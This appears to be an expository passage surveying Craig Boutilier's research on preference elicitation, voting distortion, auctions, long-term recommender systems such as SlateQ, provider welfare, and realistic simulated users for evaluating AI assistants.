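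A simpler method is to ask the question that would most improve the decision if it were the last. This can fail when only a series of questions is useful. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats. The safe one is worth 0.6. The other is worth 1 if the tenant likes both gardens and quiet streets, and 0 otherwise. The tenant has a 50% chance of liking each, independently of the other, so the second flat has an expected utility of 0.25. If the tenant says yes to gardens, this rises only to 0.5, and the safe flat is still the better choice. No single answer can change the decision, so a system using the simpler method asks no questions and chooses the safe flat, for a utility of 0.6.

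A program that looks two questions ahead asks about gardens and, if the answer is yes, about quiet streets. The second flat is right a quarter of the time, so the program's expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7 before deducting anything for the questions. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so after deducting 0.02 for each, it still comes out ahead with 0.67.

Utilities and the probabilities in gamble questions can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many states and questions. Standard POMDP methods could not handle this, so Boutilier approximated the value of each question. The approximation can be prepared in advance, which leaves less to compute while the person waits.

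The POMDP approach suits a system that has served many users and can estimate how common different tastes are. Minimax regret needs no such estimates and gives a guarantee for each individual, but the guarantee holds only if that person's answers are correct. In the earlier example, a person whose true weight is 0.2 might wrongly say that w is at least 0.5. The program would then recommend A with a stated maximum regret of 0.1, although the actual loss compared with B would be 0.6.

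### Voting and lost welfare

A ranked ballot shows which options a voter prefers, but not how strongly. For example, 100 voters might choose between plans A and B, with each voter's utilities for the two plans adding up to 1. Fifty-one voters slightly prefer A, valuing it at 0.51 and B at 0.49. The other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. Plan A wins the majority vote with a social welfare (total utility) of 51 × 0.51 = 26.01, while B would have produced 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

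*Distortion* measures how large this loss can be. For a given set of ballots, it is the highest possible value of the following ratio, over all utilities that could have led to those ballots:

distortion = (social welfare of the best alternative) / (expected social welfare of the winner)

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). In *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues asked how low distortion can be if the voting rule may use chance. In the example, a coin toss always gives an expected social welfare of 50, because each voter's two utilities add up to 1. The best plan can produce at most 75.5, so the coin toss has a distortion of at most 1.51. A majority vote on the same ballots can lose almost two thirds of the available welfare.

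Randomising helps more as the number of alternatives, *m*, grows. Without randomisation, the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee grows in proportion to *m*². Boutilier and colleagues proved that the distortion of randomised rules must grow at least as fast as √*m*, and found a rule that comes very close to this limit. With 100 alternatives, *m*² is 10,000 and √*m* is 10, although the actual distortions also depend on constant factors. They also gave an efficient method for computing the best lottery for any given set of ballots. The paper was first presented at a conference in 2012 and, according to Boutilier's list of recent papers, won the 2022 Prominent Paper Award of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

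Their rule guaranteed a distortion of at most a constant times √*m* log\* *m*. Here log\* *m* is the number of times one must take the logarithm of *m* to get a result of 1 or less, which is only 4 for 65,536 alternatives in base 2. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, removed this small gap with a rule that reaches √*m*. The rule uses committees that represent as many voters as possible. Such fairness can help keep total welfare high, because a rule that neglects the favourites of a large group may lose a great deal of welfare when that group feels strongly and everyone else is indifferent.

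All these figures describe the worst case. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) objects that such an analysis ignores how often the worst ballots occur, and so may fail to explain why some voting rules work well in practice. Boutilier and colleagues had called the worst-case model the least practical of the three in their paper. In their second model, each voter's utilities come from a known distribution that treats all alternatives alike. The best rule in this model always gives points by rank. If utilities are spread evenly over an interval, it is the *Borda count*, which gives *m* − 1 points for first place, *m* − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Their third model learns a rule from sample utilities. In tests on simulated and real data, the learned rules and the Borda count both had very low expected distortion.

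Later work also reduced worst-case distortion by adding information. Ebadian and colleagues report, for instance, that if each voter's dissatisfaction is the distance to the chosen alternative on some map of opinions, a deterministic rule can keep distortion down to 3 for any number of alternatives. They also cite a result connecting voting with elicitation, which shows that adding roughly (log *m*)² questions about the size of voters' utilities to the rankings is enough to keep distortion below a fixed limit. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) assumed that utilities depend linearly on known features of the alternatives, and tested voting rules on data from recommender systems and opinion surveys.

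### Comparing different people's utilities

A more basic objection is that adding up different people's utilities may be meaningless. Standard utility theory measures how strongly a person prefers something by the gambles they would accept. Doubling all of one voter's utilities doubles that voter's influence on the total but doesn't change which gambles they would accept, so their behaviour can't show which scale is right.

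Boutilier and colleagues concede that the theory provides little basis for such comparisons and that their assumptions do not always hold. But they argue that the assumptions hold at least approximately in many settings, such as electronic commerce, and that researchers studying auctions and similar mechanisms commonly make them too. They add that their learning method could serve other goals, such as the welfare of the worst-off person.

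This is a good defence for a group of friends choosing a restaurant. It is weaker for public policy, which they also mention as an application, because people may reasonably reject total utility as the goal. The flexibility of the learning method also does not help the √*m* results, which are about total utility. Those results originally relied on giving every voter the same total utility. Ebadian and colleagues obtained the same growth rate when each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1, so the finding does not depend on one particular way of putting voters on a common scale, though it still needs one.

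### Auctions and help with handwashing

Elicitation is difficult in a combinatorial auction, where bidders can make offers for bundles of items, because there are soon too many bundles for a bidder to value each one. Boutilier and Tuomas Sandholm published a survey chapter on this problem in 2006. The person running the auction has preferences too. A company buying supplies may care about delivery dates or the number of suppliers as well as the price, and in 2004 Boutilier, Sandholm and Rob Shields published a method for eliciting these non-price preferences. In later work with David Parkes, William Walsh and others, they designed auctions for banner advertisements that let advertisers express more detailed preferences. They also developed a way to group advertising channels automatically, which reduces the size of the problem much as grouping states does in an MDP.

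The handwashing assistant mentioned earlier, on which Boutilier also worked with Jesse Hoey and Pascal Poupart, uses a POMDP. Like an elicitation program, it has to act on something it cannot observe directly. A camera can show that someone is standing still at the sink, but not whether they have forgotten the next step or are only pausing. Prompting too early interrupts someone who needed no help, and prompting too late leaves a confused person stuck. A POMDP can weigh these two errors by the probability of each explanation and update that probability as the person responds.

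## Recommender systems and users' welfare at Google

Most recommender systems predict a user's immediate response to each item, such as the chance of a click, and show the items with the highest scores. These systems are *myopic* because they ignore how a recommendation affects what the user does later. At Google, Boutilier has worked on recommender systems that plan for the long term, first for one user at a time and then for everyone who depends on the system.

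### SlateQ

Recommendation fits the MDP model well. The state summarises the user's history and situation, the action is what the system shows, and the reward is the user's response. But most systems show a *slate* of several items at once, and every possible slate is a separate action. With 1,000 candidate videos and ten places, there are about 10³⁰ ordered slates. Ordinary Q-learning could never try more than a tiny fraction of them, and experience with one slate would not carry over to similar ones. Q-learning would also have to find the best slate within tens of milliseconds, while the user waits.

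Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by learning values for single items. Their method, SlateQ, makes two assumptions:

- The user picks at most one item from each slate.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked, whatever else was on the slate.

The value of slate A in state s is then an average over its items:

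Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i)

Here P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from the slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. The option of picking nothing counts as an item too. SlateQ needs a model of these probabilities, but many recommender systems already predict clicks. In a common model, the probability of picking an item is its appeal divided by the total appeal of the slate.

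Suppose a gossip clip has appeal 3 and long-term value 2, a documentary has appeal 1 and value 10, and picking nothing has appeal 1 and value 0. A slate with both videos is worth (3 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 3.2. If a tutorial with appeal 1 and value 6 replaces the clip, the slate is worth (6 + 10) / 3, or about 5.3. The clip lowers the slate's value by drawing clicks away from the documentary. Ie and colleagues showed how to find the best slate efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Ranking items by appeal times value is faster but can miss such effects. Here, it scores the clip and the tutorial both at 6.

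The first assumption suits YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and a return to the list counts as a new choice. The second is harder to justify, because the thumbnail of an unwatched video may make users curious and affect their later choices. Ie and colleagues acknowledged this but considered the assumption a reasonable simplification.

In their simulations, the best version of SlateQ produced 9.7 percent more engagement per session than random recommendations, while a myopic system produced 4.5 percent more. They also compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning on whole slates, in a problem with only 1,140 possible slates. There, SlateQ improved on random recommendations by 6.3 percent, while ordinary Q-learning improved on them by 2.2 percent and took about six times as long to train.

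The team then tested the method for three weeks on a small share of visitors to YouTube's homepage. The live version used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy in use. SARSA therefore avoids the assumption behind delusional bias, that the best action will follow at every later step. The control group received recommendations from YouTube's production system, which ranked videos partly by immediate engagement. The long-term method increased engagement time per session by a statistically significant amount.

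This showed that the method works on a platform with roughly a billion users, but not that it made them better off. Ie and colleagues assumed that engagement reflects "some form of user satisfaction", but a person can watch for longer and regret it afterwards, and engagement time does not measure that regret.

### Keeping providers on the platform

SlateQ plans for each user separately. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies how recommendations to one user can affect others through content providers. In their model, a provider leaves the platform if it receives too little engagement in a given period.

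Suppose two providers, A and B, each need two users per period to stay. The table gives each user's utility from each provider.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| User 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| User 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A myopic system sends users 1, 2 and 3 to A and user 4 to B, for a total of 4.0 in the first period. But B leaves because it has only one user. User 4 must then use A, and the total falls to 3.1 in every later period. If the system also sends user 3 to B from the start, both providers stay and the total is 3.8 in every period. That is 0.2 lower in the first period, but the combined total after two periods is higher, at 7.6 against 7.1.

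Mladenov and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem. For each type of request q and each provider c, the program chooses the share π(q, c) of such requests to send to that provider. Let n(q) be the expected number of requests, r(q, c) the utility of the match, and ν(c) the engagement that the provider needs. In the simplest version, the program solves:

maximise Σ n(q) π(q, c) r(q, c), summed over all q and c

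subject to Σ n(q) π(q, c) ≥ ν(c), summed over q, for every provider c that receives any requests

For each type of request, the shares must add up to 1. Every provider in the plan gets enough engagement to stay, so the system can repeat the plan indefinitely, and under the model's assumptions no other policy has a higher long-run average. Deciding which providers to keep makes the problem NP-hard. The researchers therefore solved an easier version that allows keeping a fraction of a provider, and then rounded the answer.

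They tested the method only in simulations. With a mixture of popular and niche topics, it raised the average number of surviving providers from 34.4 to 42.0. Average welfare rose from −5.68 to −3.40, on a scale where 0 is the best. The gains were smaller when topics were equally popular. The method also kept more providers and raised average utility in simulations based on film ratings and on Twitter's network of followers. These data supplied realistic tastes, but the researchers devised the rule that made providers leave.

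Mladenov and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out a good deal. It treats users' tastes and providers' thresholds as known and fixed. Providers can only stay or leave, whereas real ones might also change their subject or put less effort into their work.

### The fairness of user 3's loss

In the example, user 3 loses 0.2 in every period so that user 4 can gain 0.9. Mladenov and colleagues defend such outcomes as fairer in a utilitarian sense, in which the fairest outcome has the highest average welfare. Other views of fairness support the same choice here, because the worst-off user gets 0.8 instead of 0.1, and the largest regret, measured against a system designed for that user alone, falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

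The defence is weaker when the only argument for the sacrifice is a higher total. In one of the paper's examples, keeping a provider benefits nine users by a tiny amount each and leaves another worse off by eight times that amount. The total rises slightly, so a system that maximises welfare would keep the provider. The user who loses could reasonably object that nobody else had nearly as much at stake. The same user may also lose out in every period, simply because their tastes lie between two providers. And the total is meaningful only if different users' utilities are comparable, which is as doubtful here as in voting.

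Mladenov and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to subtract a multiple of the largest regret from total welfare. The designer chooses the multiple and so decides how much to protect individuals. They also found that users sacrifice less when each additional good recommendation matters less to them. In simulations with the steepest decline, the largest regret was 0.40 times average welfare, compared with 0.60 when every recommendation counted equally. They concede that a utilitarian approach "may not always be appropriate".

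### Recommender ecosystems

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz extended the argument from this one model to a research programme. They imagined a recommender system with complete information about users' tastes and full control over what creators produce. Even this system would face trade-offs, because moving a creator towards one audience may take good content away from another. Real systems also have to deal with creators who have their own interests and information that the system lacks.

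The three researchers therefore proposed treating recommendation as a problem of mechanism design. Designers would define a *social choice function*, a formula that combines the utilities of users, creators and others into a single goal. It could include penalties for effects on society, such as polarisation. Textbook mechanisms often require participants to state all their preferences, which is impractical with millions of items. A recommender system would instead have to combine answers to a few questions with evidence from participants' behaviour.

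They also want platforms to share more information with creators. A creator whose videos attract few viewers cannot easily tell whether nobody wants the subject, the videos are poor, or rivals already serve the audience. Each case calls for a different response, and the platform often has the data to tell which it is. It could point creators to neglected audiences without revealing any individual's preferences.

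Writing down a formula does not show that its trade-offs are right. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Arrow's theorem and related results on the limits of collective choice. They still expect writing one down to help, because it makes designers state trade-offs that their systems would otherwise make implicitly. This does not settle who should choose the formula, and a platform's commercial interests may differ from its users' interests.

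### What engagement does not measure

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question and the related problem of measurement. Boutilier was one of 21 authors, who came from universities, civil society groups, the BBC and companies including Google, Meta and Spotify, so the paper's positions cannot be attributed to him individually.

The group defines engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to someone. The correlation is loose, since people also click out of habit or addiction, or for lack of anything better they know of. If older people read more slowly, a system that relies on reading time will overestimate how much they like what they read. Effects on well-being may take months to develop and may never show in a person's behaviour on the platform.

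The group thinks the most promising remedy is to ask users about their experience. A platform can survey a small fraction of them, train a model to predict how the rest would answer, and use the predictions to rank items. Companies already did this, but there was almost no public research on it. The wording of a survey affects the answers, and people like to give respectable ones. Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure. In an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by the group, people were more satisfied with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects.

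Reinforcement learning could in principle plan for well-being over months, given a good measure of it. But a system rewarded for engagement might learn to change people's tastes to keep them watching. Several simulations have produced this effect, but the evidence from real platforms is mixed. When researchers paid Americans to leave social media for several weeks, polarisation on political issues fell slightly. In a similar study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a measure of ethnic polarisation rose. The concern applies directly to methods like SlateQ, because a system that plans further ahead can do more harm if it has the wrong goal.

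Stray and colleagues raise objections to their own programme. Any metric can stop tracking a value once a system optimises for that metric. There is also no neutral way to combine people's preferences, because someone must first decide whose preferences count and on what questions. They ask, for example, whether a platform should refuse diet videos to a user who requests them but appears to have an eating disorder, but leave the question open. They note that methods for balancing the interests of users and providers, including the 2020 matching method, had not yet been deployed.

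The group recommends no specific regulatory policy but criticises terms that engineers cannot apply, such as "amplification". Suppose a law defined amplification as a topic's share of views divided by its share of posts. A topic with 10 percent of views and 5 percent of posts would score 2. If its supporters flooded the platform until it had 12 percent of views and 20 percent of posts, its score would fall to 0.6, although more people would be seeing it.

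### Eliciting preferences with generative models

Language models make it easier to ask users what they want. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about a person's taste in films. They prepared the training data as follows:

1. Start with a complete written profile and sort its contents from general to specific.
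2. Have a larger language model write a question that would reveal the most specific item, then delete that item.
3. Repeat until the profile is empty.

The smaller model then learned the reverse task of producing, from a partial profile, the question that would reveal the next item. As intended, its questions tended to cover genres first, then directors, and later details such as special effects.

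In tests, the questioning model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers compared the profile it built with the original. The score for overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 with training and 0.40 without. The simulated user was another language model, and no real users took part. A better simulated user raised the score even when the questioner stayed the same. The score also does not measure welfare, because a complete profile is useful only if it leads to better recommendations. Unlike Boutilier's earlier elicitation methods, this one does not value questions by how much their answers could improve the decision.

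*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, describes PASTA, an image-generation system that learns from real people's choices. A user enters a short description, and the system shows 16 images in four columns, with each column based on a different elaboration of the description. The user picks the best column, and the process repeats for five rounds. In each round, a language model proposes 25 elaborations, and a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, selects four. As in SlateQ, the value of a set of elaborations is calculated from the values of its members, here by averaging them.

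About 100 paid raters supplied more than 7,000 sessions. The team used these and public data to build simulated users, which generated another 30,000 sessions. Training on the real sessions made the system better than an untrained language model, and training on both kinds of sessions worked best. Training on simulated sessions alone made it slightly worse. The simulated users always chose what they liked best, whereas real people are also influenced by things such as an image's position on the screen.

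When raters compared the final images directly, PASTA did 85 percent better than the untrained model in relative terms, which is good evidence that people preferred its images. For an image that someone requests, that preference is probably close to what matters, but it isn't much help in judging systems that people use for hours every day.

### Realistic simulated users

PASTA's results show why the quality of simulated users matters. Developers need them because experiments with real people are slow and expensive, but a system that pleases an unrealistic simulated user may fail with a real one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread requests and dwelt on trivia. After each task, participants reviewed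 the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration at a rate of 0.16 with the bad assistant, compared with 0.06 otherwise.

The team proposed three tests for a simulated user. Its behaviour should match human statistics, such as message length and how often users reject a suggestion. A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones should have difficulty doing so. Finally, the simulated user should react as people do to an assistant unlike any in its training data, for instance by becoming more frustrated with a bad one.

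All three simulators the team tested fell clearly short of realism. Those that drew on the human conversations did better than the one given only written instructions, especially with unfamiliar behaviour. The tests measure realism, and the participants' ratings measure satisfaction and frustration during a paid task. Neither shows whether a purchase would have served the buyer well, which depends on how the clothes turn out once worn.

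Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, found a flaw, which they call *look-ahead bias*, in a common way of controlling how simulated users behave. Suppose a developer wants to simulate customers who give up. The usual method is to label old conversations by how they ended and train a model to imitate those with the label "gave up". But some of those customers gave up because the old assistant kept forgetting their size. The simulated customer's ending is fixed from the first message, so it may leave even when a new assistant doesn't make that mistake.

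They also proved that, when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one, the variance of the evaluation grows geometrically with the number of turns. If each turn multiplied it by 1.2, 20 turns would multiply it by about 38, making the results too noisy to use. The version of the paper listed by Google Research describes several remedies. Developers can limit the instructions to traits that exist before the conversation starts, such as a customer's patience, update the instructions at each turn, or have the model take the new assistant's behaviour into account directly. In tests on ConvApparel and on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the corrected simulators preserved the variety of human behaviour and worked with unfamiliar assistants. These tests, too, compare simulated conversations with real ones, so they can show whether a simulated customer is realistic but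 not whether an assistant is good for its users.
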